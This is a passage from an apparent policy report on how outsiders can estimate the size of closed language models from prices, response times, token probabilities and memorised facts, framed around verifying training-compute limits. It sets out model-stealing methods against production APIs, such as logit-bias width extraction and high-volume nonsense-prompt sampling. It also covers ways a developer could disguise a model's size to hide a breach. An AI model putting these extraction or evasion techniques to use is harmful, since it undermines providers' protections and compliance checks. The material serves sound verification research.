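The best-known estimates of this kind come from *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), an Epoch AI newsletter from that December. OpenAI was then serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at about 55 tokens a second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. GPT-4o was therefore probably much smaller than either of the earlier models.

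To work out how much smaller, Erdil calculated the trade-off between speed and cost for GPT-4 and for hypothetical scaled-down versions of it, running on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. Using both price and speed rules out many combinations that fit the price alone. In the table above, for example, a model with 3.6 trillion parameters matches a price of $10 but would generate only about four tokens a second on eight H100s. After allowing for a markup, Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or around 200 billion parameters in total, and warned that this "could easily be off by a factor of 2". The parameter estimate also relies on a leaked figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, so any error in that figure carries over.

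Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at about 60 tokens a second and cost $15 per million output tokens. With very efficient serving, Anthropic might have broken even at that price and speed on a model as large as the original GPT-4. Erdil assumed that Anthropic was making a healthy profit and guessed that Sonnet had about 400 billion parameters. Sonnet also barely slowed down on very long inputs, which suggested a fairly large model. This estimate depends more on judgement than the one for GPT-4o, because a different assumption about Anthropic's profits could have raised it severalfold.

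Nobody outside the two companies has been able to check either number. Unofficial figures that surfaced later that month matched Erdil's 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, but gave only about 175 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated sizes from the obscure facts that models had memorised, and initially put GPT-4o at 720 billion, 3.6 times Erdil's estimate. But *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* found that Li's results changed greatly with the scoring rules, and Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Li's figure is therefore weak evidence against Erdil's.

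Models of known size offer a fairer test of the approach, and the results are mixed. The 2023 paper *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* compared the actual response times of ten models, with 6 to 530 billion parameters, against the times their designs implied. Some ran much slower than they could have because the provider used older chips or less efficient software, so an estimate based on speed would have overstated their size. Epoch's 2026 calculation, for a known model on known chips, predicted 640,000 tokens a second for a GB200 rack, but only 400,000 after Epoch adjusted it to match the test runs. Since the calculation was off by a factor of 1.6 in the easiest case, accuracy within a factor of 2 seems optimistic for a closed model on unknown hardware. Other methods that rely on timing are no more precise so far. *Black-Box Inference of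 LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

### Fitting a curve to prices

Another approach is to look for a statistical relationship between price and size, without considering the hardware. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, started from a dataset of about 276 models as of April 2026 and fitted a curve to those with known sizes and prices. They used input prices because the extra tokens that reasoning models write make output prices harder to interpret. The curve explained 46% of the variation. Separate fits for each year explained 53% for 2024, 45% for 2025 and 58% for 2026.

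Li then used the yearly curves to estimate the sizes of closed models. Claude Opus 4.6, priced at $5 per million input tokens, came out at 46 trillion parameters, with a range from 14 to 150 trillion. These numbers are hard to take seriously because the largest open-weight model Li used for calibration had 1.6 trillion parameters, and 46 trillion is far beyond the sizes at which anyone can check the curve.

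The estimates are also very sensitive to price. Opus 4.6 costs twice as much as GPT-5.4 and is estimated to be four times as large, so estimated size on the 2026 curve rises roughly with the square of price. GPT-5.2, at $1.75, is cheaper than GPT-5.4, at $2.50, but its estimate is more than six times as large (74 trillion parameters against 11.5 trillion), only because it dates from December 2025 and the 2025 curve applies. GPT-5.2 Pro costs 12 times as much as GPT-5.2, and its estimate is about 145,000 trillion parameters. Premoli and colleagues accept that this estimate is probably wrong and suggest that very high prices partly reflect premium positioning.

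Premium pricing probably distorts the other estimates as well. Most models of known size are open-weight, and any company with enough chips can sell access to them. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* argues that competition should push the price of such a model towards the cost of running it. A closed model's developer alone sets its price and can charge for quality. If the curve comes mostly from models with thin margins, applying it to a model with a thick margin treats profit as running cost and overestimates the number of parameters. Squaring the price makes the error larger.

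Token prices are a noisy measure of model size even for open-weight models, which competing providers can serve. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that the price of the same model often varied by a factor of ten between providers, though size predicted price fairly well within a single provider's catalogue. That pattern is hard to use for a closed developer, because the sizes of its earlier models are usually unknown too. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that models with similar numbers of active parameters could have quite different prices, and that many providers stayed close to the official price. A regression that treats those providers' prices as independent data points overstates the evidence.

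Any curve relating price to model size also goes out of date. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had been falling remarkably fast. Smaller models account for part of the fall, but better chips and software also lower the price of a model whose size stays the same. In June 2026, The Information reported in *Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack, OpenAI Cuts Inference Costs in Half* that OpenAI's serving costs had halved. If OpenAI had passed that saving on to customers, an outsider using last year's curve would have concluded that its models had shrunk, even if their size had not changed.

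### What a rival laboratory can add

A rival developer has to guess less than Epoch AI or an academic does. It serves large models itself, so it knows what its chips achieve in practice, how many tokens speculative decoding yields, and how far it can compress parameters before customers notice. It also has records of typical request lengths and batch sizes. It can plot the speed and cost of its own models of several sizes and see which one best matches the competitor's product.

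An observer can gather more than one data point per model. A fast mode gives a second combination of speed and price for the same parameters, and a model sold through several cloud companies may run on several kinds of chip. These observations would rule out some explanations, such as that a model is large but runs on unusually fast hardware.

The competitor may use chips that the rival has never operated, such as the ones Google designs for itself, and the rival still doesn't know the competitor's profit margin. A threefold uncertainty in that margin produces a threefold uncertainty in model size N, and therefore in training compute. If the compute ceiling were 10^26 FLOP, a model with a central estimate of 2 × 10^26 could still be under it.

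Pope is more hopeful about margins, arguing that companies have to price close to their costs because competitors could otherwise undercut them. That may become true if leading models become interchangeable, but it is hard to reconcile with margins of 70% to 90% or with the prices of Anthropic's fast modes. Anthropic charged $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for the fast versions of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, six times the standard price. For the fast version of Opus 4.8, it charged $10 and $50. This threefold drop could reflect a smaller model, better hardware or a smaller profit, and the price list doesn't show which.

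### Misleading a rival on purpose

A company that had trained past a compute ceiling would want its model to look small, which means making it cheap and fast. Suppose the model costs $5 per million output tokens to serve and would normally sell for $25, a margin of 80%. A rival who assumes that margin will estimate the cost correctly. If the company cuts the price to $12.50, the same rival will infer a cost of $2.50 and a model half the true size. The company's profit per million tokens falls from $20 to $7.50, though new customers might make up some of the loss if it has enough chips to serve them. To make the model look a fifth of its true size, the company would have to cut the price to $5, which is what the model costs to serve.

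Hiding a factor of 2 is therefore expensive, but a developer can afford it, especially with high margins. An honest price cut looks the same to a rival as one meant to mislead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. A rival who assumed a constant margin would conclude that the new model was 20% smaller, but Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to run it or decided to charge less.

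Speed is harder to fake, because a large model has to run on real hardware at the speed customers see. A company could make it respond faster by using smaller batches and more chips per model, but it couldn't then use those extra chips for research or other customers. Slowing a model down is easy, but that makes the model look larger, which doesn't help a company in breach. A fast, cheap model is therefore better evidence of a small N than a slow, expensive one is of a large N, since any company can charge a high price or run its servers inefficiently.

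The cheapest way for a company to mislead a competitor about its model's size would be to give fast replies only to accounts that seem to belong to that competitor. A few testers use a tiny share of the company's capacity, so it could serve them on almost idle machines at little expense. The competitor can guard against this by buying access through ordinary customers and cloud resellers, and by comparing its measurements with those of independent testers. Public prices are harder to manipulate this way, because the company would have to give every customer a discount big enough to mislead the competitor.

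## Measuring a model's internal dimensions through its API

Token prices and response speeds depend on a developer's hardware and profit margin, which a rival has to guess. The probabilities that a model assigns to its next token depend much less on either. For a while in 2024, an outsider could use these probabilities to work out a closed model's width. Width and depth (the number of layers) together largely determine the model's size, N.

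Developers have since removed many of the API features that made this possible. A newer method needs less information, but it is far more expensive, and its inventors tested it only on open models.

### Why the output reveals the width

A language model represents each token in a text as a list of h numbers, called a hidden vector, where h is the model's width. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden vector by a final table of parameters to get one score for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can write. It then converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The vocabulary is much larger than the width, so the scores can't all vary independently. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, computes 128,256 scores from 4,096 numbers.

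Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two. Call the two hidden numbers p and q, and suppose the final layer computes the five scores as p, q, p + q, p − q and 2p + q. Three prompts might then give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, −1, 4 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 2, 7 |
| C | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 5, 10 |

An outsider can see from the scores alone that, in every position, C's score is twice B's minus A's. The list of scores for any further prompt will also be a combination of A's and B's lists. The rank is the smallest number of lists that can be combined to produce all the others. Here it is two, the same as the width. If the width were three, the outsider would normally need three lists.

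Real scores contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of others. Researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in which the lists vary and gives a singular value measuring the amount of variation in each. The first h singular values are large and the rest are close to zero. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) found that the values for a toy model of width 64 fell by fourteen orders of magnitude after the 64th.

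APIs return at most the logarithms of the probabilities of a few top tokens, often five, rather than the scores themselves. These logarithms are enough to recover the differences between scores, because each one equals the token's score minus a constant that is the same for every token.

To see the other tokens, the 2024 methods used logit bias, a setting that lets customers add a number to the scores of chosen tokens. In the toy model, prompt A's top token is the fifth, with a score of 4. If the outsider adds 100 to the first token's score, the API will show the first token 97 above the fifth. Subtracting the 100 gives −3, the true difference between the first token's score of 1 and the fifth's score of 4. An API that shows five tokens can reveal four new scores per request, because the original top token must be included as the reference. A full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 would take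 25,000 requests, but the outsider needs only slightly more than h tokens from each list to find the width.

### The 2024 measurements

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried the method on six open models and got within one dimension of the true width for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, they got 757. They then found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

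The researchers then measured five closed OpenAI models, with the company's permission. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, and each measurement cost $1 or $2. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right, but asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 widths.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness independently and did publish an estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only make a model look wider. A forum post about the paper,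 *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, gave about even odds that the width was instead 4,608, which lies inside the measured range and suits the layout of Nvidia's A100 chips. At the same depth, a width of 4,608 would mean about 27% more parameters than a width of 4,096.

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. The method costs about ten times as much if the API doesn't allow logit bias and token probabilities in the same request, and it doesn't work if the API doesn't offer logit bias.

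### From width to size

Most of the parameters in a dense model sit in matrices whose sides are fixed multiples of the width, so the number of parameters per layer grows with the square of h. For models built like Meta's Llama 3 8B, the total is roughly

N ≈ 13Lh² + 2Vh

Here L is the number of layers and V is the size of the vocabulary. The second term counts the parameters in the table that turns tokens into vectors at the start and in the table that turns vectors into scores at the end. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, which gives 7.0 billion parameters for the first term and 1.05 billion for the second. The sum, 8.0 billion, matches the model's actual parameter count.

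Width alone leaves a lot open. All five of these open-weight models have a width of 2,048:

| Model | Layers | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 1.24 billion | 1.24 billion |
| OLMo 2 1B | 16 | 1.48 billion | 1.48 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 16 | 6.92 billion | 1.28 billion |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36 | 3.09 billion | 3.09 billion |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 48 | 30.5 billion | 3.4 billion |

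OLMo 2 1B and OLMoE have the same width and depth, but OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with nearly five times as many parameters. Each OLMoE layer contains 64 experts and uses 8 of them for each token. Its developer could have added more experts without changing the width or depth, so you can't work out the total number of parameters from those two measurements alone.

A compute ceiling depends on active parameters, which the formula estimates more accurately. It gives 3.2 billion for Qwen 3 30B-A3B and 1.1 billion for OLMoE, and it is within 30% of the true active count for two IBM mixture-of-experts designs. It works only because developers have tended to use about as much computation per token as a dense model of the same width and depth would. If OLMoE used 16 experts per token instead of 8, it would have about 2.1 billion active parameters, but the formula would still give 1.1 billion.

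The depth is also much harder to find than the width, because the layers below the last one aren't simple multiplications. Khilar showed that very different inner layers can produce identical output. In one toy model, 87.5% of the parameters in an inner matrix could change without affecting any answer. An outsider can't recover those parameters from the output, so finding the depth takes another kind of evidence.

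### NightVision

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes NightVision, a method that estimates a model's depth from response times. To estimate the width, it needs only the probability of the single token the model picks, without logit bias or a list of top tokens.

An outsider has to compare the same tokens across many prompts, but a model answering a sensible prompt keeps picking the same few tokens. NightVision therefore sends nonsense prompts, such as five random characters from Arabic, Braille and emoji. These give the model little basis for predicting the next token, so it spreads its probability over many tokens. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of token more random, spreads it further.

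The software sends each of 20,000 prompts up to a million times and records every token that comes back, along with its probability. It then throws out the prompts and tokens with the most gaps until every remaining prompt has a probability for every remaining token. It looks for the rank of the resulting table, as the 2024 methods did. But the singular values now tail off gradually instead of dropping sharply, so the software picks the point where the curve bends most and rounds up to a multiple of 128.

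Across 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average, and by 9% for mixture-of-experts models. The estimate was exactly right for 4 models and within 10% for 12. The worst errors were between 49% and 64%.

For the depth, NightVision measures the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the start of the reply. If the prompt is very long, the model spends most of that time comparing the prompt's tokens with one another, once in every layer. The delay is then roughly

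T ≈ βLℓ²h + α

Here ℓ is the number of tokens in the prompt. The constants β and α depend on the hardware and software, and the researchers estimated them from models whose dimensions they knew. Timing prompts of several lengths gives the product Lh, and dividing by the estimated width h gives the depth L. A formula like the one above then gives the number of parameters.

When the researchers supplied the correct width, the average errors in depth and parameter count were both about 53% for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and often over 100% for smaller models. When they used NightVision's own width estimates for the larger models, the average errors were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. If the estimated parameter count were 65% too low, a training run of 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP would appear to fall just within a limit of 10^26 FLOP, even if the rival knew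 the exact number of training tokens.

### Why closed frontier models are harder

The researchers tested NightVision only on open models, which had 135 million to 30 billion parameters and widths of at most 4,096. They ran each model on a single chip and sent it one timing request at a time. A commercial service may split a long prompt across many chips while handling other customers' requests, and either would change the delay. The paper lists mixture-of-experts deployments and varied serving conditions among the cases where its timing method has not been tested.

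The timing formula also assumes that every layer compares all the tokens in the prompt. The Qwen 3.5 models replace that step in some layers with one that takes less compute, so the researchers had to fit those models separately. An outsider might not know whether a closed model does the same.

Wider models need more samples, and too few samples make a model look narrower than it is. For Llama 3.1 8B, even with the largest number of samples, the bend appeared somewhere between 1,655 and 3,077, well below the true width of 4,096. A frontier model is probably much wider, so the most likely error is an underestimate, which would favour a company that had exceeded a compute ceiling.

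NightVision is also expensive. It typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $3.2 million at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens. A large AI company could afford that, but at about 40 tokens per request it would have to send 10 billion requests, or nearly 4,000 a second for a month, and the model's developer would almost certainly notice.

A developer could also disguise the width by padding the final hidden vector with random noise. Carlini and colleagues, who suggest this, show how it could make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. But padding would make the model look bigger, so it wouldn't help a company in breach.

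A model can also look narrower than it is, since the rank shows only how many dimensions reach the output. One of Khilar's toy models had a width of 64 but used only 40 dimensions, and the method gave a width of 40 with no sign of an error. A developer could get the same effect on purpose by compressing the hidden vector into fewer dimensions just before the final layer, though this might make the model's predictions worse. At a given depth, mistaking 64 for 40 would cut the estimated size of the layers by about 60%.

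### What access a rival has

NightVision's width estimate still depends on the API returning at least one probability, and many APIs no longer return any. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that only 23% of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter returned token probabilities. OpenRouter resells access to hundreds of models, and an endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Many of the endpoints that returned probabilities served open-weight models, whose width is public anyway, but others served OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and every available model from xAI.

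Two months earlier, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) wrote in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues' direct test is better evidence about xAI, but neither paper suggests that an outsider could get these probabilities from Anthropic.

Newer models are more restrictive. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an OpenAI error message that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although the user still got some logprobs from GPT-5.1. Users of GPT-5 also reported that it accepted only a temperature of 1, whereas NightVision uses 2.

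Google's customers similarly report, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that log probabilities suddenly stopped working on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, got no probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash but did from the older 2.5 Flash. These complaints are about models that came before GPT-6 and Gemini 4. Unless the companies have since reversed these changes, a rival can't use either the 2024 method or NightVision's width estimate on the models a training limit would concern.

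Where token probabilities are available, they can also help detect when a developer has replaced a model without announcing it. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They estimate that monitoring one endpoint this way would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The test can detect one step of extra training, but it can't distinguish a new model from a change of software or chips. A change in width would be much stronger evidence of a new pretraining run, because a developer normally fixes the width before pretraining starts.

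A rival may also lack permission to measure a model's dimensions. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers to reverse-engineer Claude or use it to build competing products. Anthropic said OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it called standard industry practice. That exception would cover most of the capability tests a rival might want to run, but measuring the width looks more like reverse engineering. Even Carlini and colleagues, who were doing academic research, tested only the models for which they had OpenAI's approval.

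Rivals could get access through a reseller or another customer, but the provider's terms would still apply, and billions of nonsense prompts would stand out on any account. Models restricted to approved customers are harder to reach, though a rival can sometimes measure a more widely available model built on the same underlying model. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share one, so a measurement of Fable's width would also hold for Mythos.

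These obstacles are mostly a matter of policy, and companies that agreed to a training limit could remove them for one another. If a developer gave its competitors a private endpoint with the old features, the competitors could check a width of 16,384 with about 67 million requests. At Fable 5.2's prices and about ten tokens per request, that would cost less than $10,000, compared with millions for NightVision. The competitors would still need to confirm that the private endpoint ran the same model customers were using.

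## Estimating model size from what a model has memorised

Even if an API hides every token probability, an outsider may be able to estimate a model's size by testing how many facts it can recall. For example, a model can't work out from anything else it has learned that Eliot, a town in Maine, dates from 1810. If it reliably gives the right year, it must have stored the year in its parameters during training. A larger model has room for more facts like this one. This method doesn't require guessing at the model's hardware or its developer's profit margin.

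### From facts to parameters

A fact that can't be derived from other facts takes a minimum number of bits to store. If a town could equally have been founded in any year between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, so storing the date takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. A parameter can hold only a few bits, usually estimated at 2 to 4. A model that could recall a billion such dates would therefore need at least 9 billion ÷ 4, or about 2.3 billion, parameters, however well its developer trained it.

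The evidence supports the claim that better methods don't help a model of a given size memorise more facts, though they have greatly improved reasoning. Bojie Li compared open-weight models of the same size released at different times. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, rose by about 2 percentage points a month, while scores on obscure facts rose by about 0.1 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

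The number of bits a model can store per parameter is less certain. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on invented biographies. The models could store about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. Adding seven tokens of junk for every useful one then reduced the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, and measured 3.6 bits per parameter. A similar test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8.

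The minimum size still holds if a model stores facts inefficiently. A model that stores only half a bit per parameter needs more parameters to hold the same facts. The minimum would be wrong only if parameters could hold more than 4 bits each.

A bigger problem is that nobody can count everything a model knows. Li's current test has 1,311 questions. At 9 bits each, the answers come to about 12,000 bits, which would fit into 3,000 parameters, so even a perfect score would prove almost nothing about the size of a model with hundreds of billions. Researchers instead treat the questions as a sample of what a model knows, and use models of known size to relate scores to size. This statistical estimate can be too high as well as too low.

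### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Li published the first version of his test, Incompressible Knowledge Probes, in April 2026 and later revised it. The test began with 1,400 questions. GPT-5 generated most of the easy ones, but it couldn't generate hard ones, because a model can't generate questions about facts it hasn't memorised. Li took most of the harder questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer scientists and their papers.

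He sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 using six landmark models of increasing capability. A question belongs in the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Norway. The seventh has questions that none of the landmarks could answer, such as which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). A model's overall score is the average of its scores on the seven tiers.

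In the revised version, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.159 log₁₀ P + 0.242

Here A is the score as a fraction and P is the total number of parameters in billions. Every tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, we turn the formula around:

P = 10^((A − 0.242)/0.159)

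GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.826 and dividing by 0.159 gives 3.67, so the estimate is 10^3.67 billion parameters, or about 4.7 trillion. A score one percentage point higher would have raised the estimate by 16%.

To test such estimates, Li left out each open model in turn, refitted the line and estimated the missing model's size. The median fold error was 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 2. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it, or 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Li also treated the size of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, as unknown and estimated it at about 1 trillion parameters. Willison (2026) later gave the size as 753 billion, so Li's estimate was too high by a factor of 1.4.

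These figures somewhat understate the error, because Li excluded models that refused too many questions or whose post-training had damaged their recall. An outsider can't tell whether a closed model belongs in that group. The error can be very large. The method estimated 22 billion parameters for Hermes 3, a fine-tuned version of a Llama model with 405 billion.

### Why recall tracks total parameters

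A mixture-of-experts model sends different questions to different experts, so it can store a fact in any expert and still retrieve it when needed. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts, in which each token used only 8.8% of the parameters, and found that a dense model with the same total number of parameters could store only 1.3 times as much.

In Li's data, too, total parameters predict scores better than active parameters do. Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters explain 41%. Part of that gap arises because most of the models have similar numbers of active parameters, which weakens any correlation with scores. In the first version of the test, the difference was much smaller, with a median fold error of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones.

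Either way, recall is better evidence of total parameters than of the active ones that a compute ceiling depends on.

### Why models of the same size get different scores

A model may fail to answer a question even though it has stored the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But when asked directly, in several wordings, they could not recall 25% to 33% of the facts without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

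Reasoning can help a model answer factual questions even when there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the repeated phrase "Let me think". Accuracy on a set of factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, apparently because the extra tokens gave the model more computation before it had to answer. Real reasoning helped more because it also brought up related facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can also make stored facts easier to recall, without adding new ones.

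On Li's test, reasoning raised scores by only 2.3 points on average, but the effect varied a lot. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but its estimated size was 2.2 trillion with reasoning and 181 billion without.

Refusals can affect the estimate just as much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. The newer model would be about 22 times smaller by Li's formula. More likely, Anthropic had trained it to admit when it was unsure. It declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for the older model.

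Refusals and poor recall make a model look smaller than it is, but its training data can make it look larger. The more often a fact appears in the training text, the more likely a model is to remember it. Li compared the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page with the share of models that answered correctly for 78 of his questions, and found a correlation of 0.77. A developer that trained more heavily on Wikipedia could therefore get a higher score from the same number of parameters. For whatever reason, DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but scored like a model with 1.5 trillion.

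### The replication

The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had nearly 10 trillion parameters, and the figure spread quickly online. Two outside researchers then reran the analysis with Li's code and found two serious problems.

One problem was in the scoring. A correct answer earned a point, a wrong answer lost a point, and a refusal counted as zero, so a model that guessed badly could get a negative score on a hard tier. According to the paper, these negative scores were kept, but the code raised them to zero. This raised small models' scores most, because they guess more. The line relating score to size therefore became flatter, so a given difference in score implied a bigger difference in size. A model that scored 10 points higher than another would look 4.8 times as large with this floor at zero, and 2.3 times as large without it.

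The other problem was that some questions were flawed. The researchers flagged 131 as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several people or places shared a name. This affected 86 of the 345 questions about computer scientists. Another question asked for the highest peak in Bangladesh, but newer surveys had changed the answer.

Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 41 trillion to 4.7 trillion. The estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about 1 trillion parameters, fell from 3.1 trillion to 680 billion, which is closer to its actual size. But removing the floor made the line fit the open models less well, and the interval for GPT-5.5 widened to between 256 billion and 8.3 trillion. The researchers warned readers not to treat 1.5 trillion as a confident estimate either.

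A commenter fairly objected that removing the floor was no more "correct" than keeping it, since any scoring rule is arbitrary and the original one predicted the known sizes better. Li replied that he and his AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days without outside review. He then recalculated GPT-5.5's size under 12 combinations of penalty, floor and reference models. The results ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, which shows why the dispute is hard to settle.

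Li had chosen the scoring rule that best fitted the open models, but several rules fitted them about equally well. With no penalty for wrong answers, the line explained 91% of the variation and gave an estimate of 7.6 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. With a half-point penalty and no floor, it explained 88% and gave 3.1 trillion. The replicators also tried a quarter-point penalty, which fitted better than Li's original rule. Its estimates for closed models seemed too low to them, but nobody could check this because the true sizes are secret.

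The revision drops the penalty, so a wrong answer counts the same as a refusal. No score can then fall below zero, so the floor no longer matters. Li also removed 89 flawed questions. These changes improve the method, but the estimates still depend on the scoring rule. Under the other rules listed in the revised paper, the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranges from just under 1 trillion to 4.9 trillion parameters. The choice of rule also affects companies differently. A heavy penalty raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion, because the model often declines to answer, and lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1 from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion, because that model nearly always guesses.

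Two of Li's main findings held up in every test the replicators ran. Scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of model size, and at a fixed size they don't measurably improve over time. The second finding held when the replicators controlled for developer and model family, and in the revision Li found it again in 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026.

This gives a rival an advantage over ordinary benchmarks, where a higher score could come from more compute or from better methods. But Li's data are still consistent with a rise of up to 0.33 points a month, which would make models of constant size look about 1.8 times larger every year. The trend could also reverse. If developers rely more on synthetic data and reinforcement learning, they may stop devoting compute to obscure facts, and their new models would look smaller than they are.

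### Beyond the largest open-weight model

Estimates of GPT-5.5's size vary so much between scoring rules because its score is higher than those of nearly all the models used to fit the line. The only models at the top end of the fit are DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 1.6 trillion parameters, and the Kimi models, at about 1 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an unreliable reference point because its own estimate changes twelvefold depending on whether it reasons. Below 1 trillion parameters, there are dozens of models to fit, so the line changes little whichever rule Li uses. Above that, a small change in slope can move an estimate by trillions of parameters.

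The way scores rise with size also gives reason to expect the straight line to bend. The score on each tier follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off near 100%. Because the seven tiers rise one after another, their average looks like a straight line over a wide range of sizes. But GPT-5.5 already scores at least 95% on the first five tiers, 67% on the sixth and 20% on the seventh, so a larger model could improve much only on the last two.

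The steepest tier in Li's data rises by about 30 points for each tenfold increase in size. Even if both remaining tiers rose that fast, the average would gain only 2 × 30 ÷ 7, or about 8.5 points, roughly half what the line assumes. Any further gain in score would then require a much larger increase in size than the formula implies, so the formula would underestimate the size of the largest models.

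The sixth tier consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly. This inflates that model's score, so Li leaves the Gemini 3 family out of his estimates.

Other developers could estimate model size better than Li. A company that has trained models with 2, 4 and 8 trillion parameters can add them to the line, but it still wouldn't know how often its competitor's training data mentioned the answers.

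### Recognising a new training run

Li's questions can also provide evidence of shared training, without relying on the size formula. When two models both get an obscure question wrong, they rarely give the same wrong answer unless they share some training. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which appear to be the same underlying model, agreed on 56% of the questions they both got wrong. For pairs of models from different companies, the median agreement was zero.

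Comparing two models' wrong answers could help a rival tell whether a release is an update to an old model or was newly pretrained, which would matter if companies had agreed to pause pretraining. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer to 89% of the questions they both got wrong, and Anthropic describes 4.1 as a post-training update. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the figure was less than 10%, which Li interprets as a sign of a new training run, although a heavily modified old model could produce the same result.

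The samples are small, with only nine questions in the Opus comparison. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 come from different companies but agreed on 38% of 21 questions. Models can pick up the same mistakes if one learns from the other's outputs or both learn from the same synthetic data. A low match between two releases would give a rival reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that there was a new pretraining run.

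### Lower bounds from famous texts

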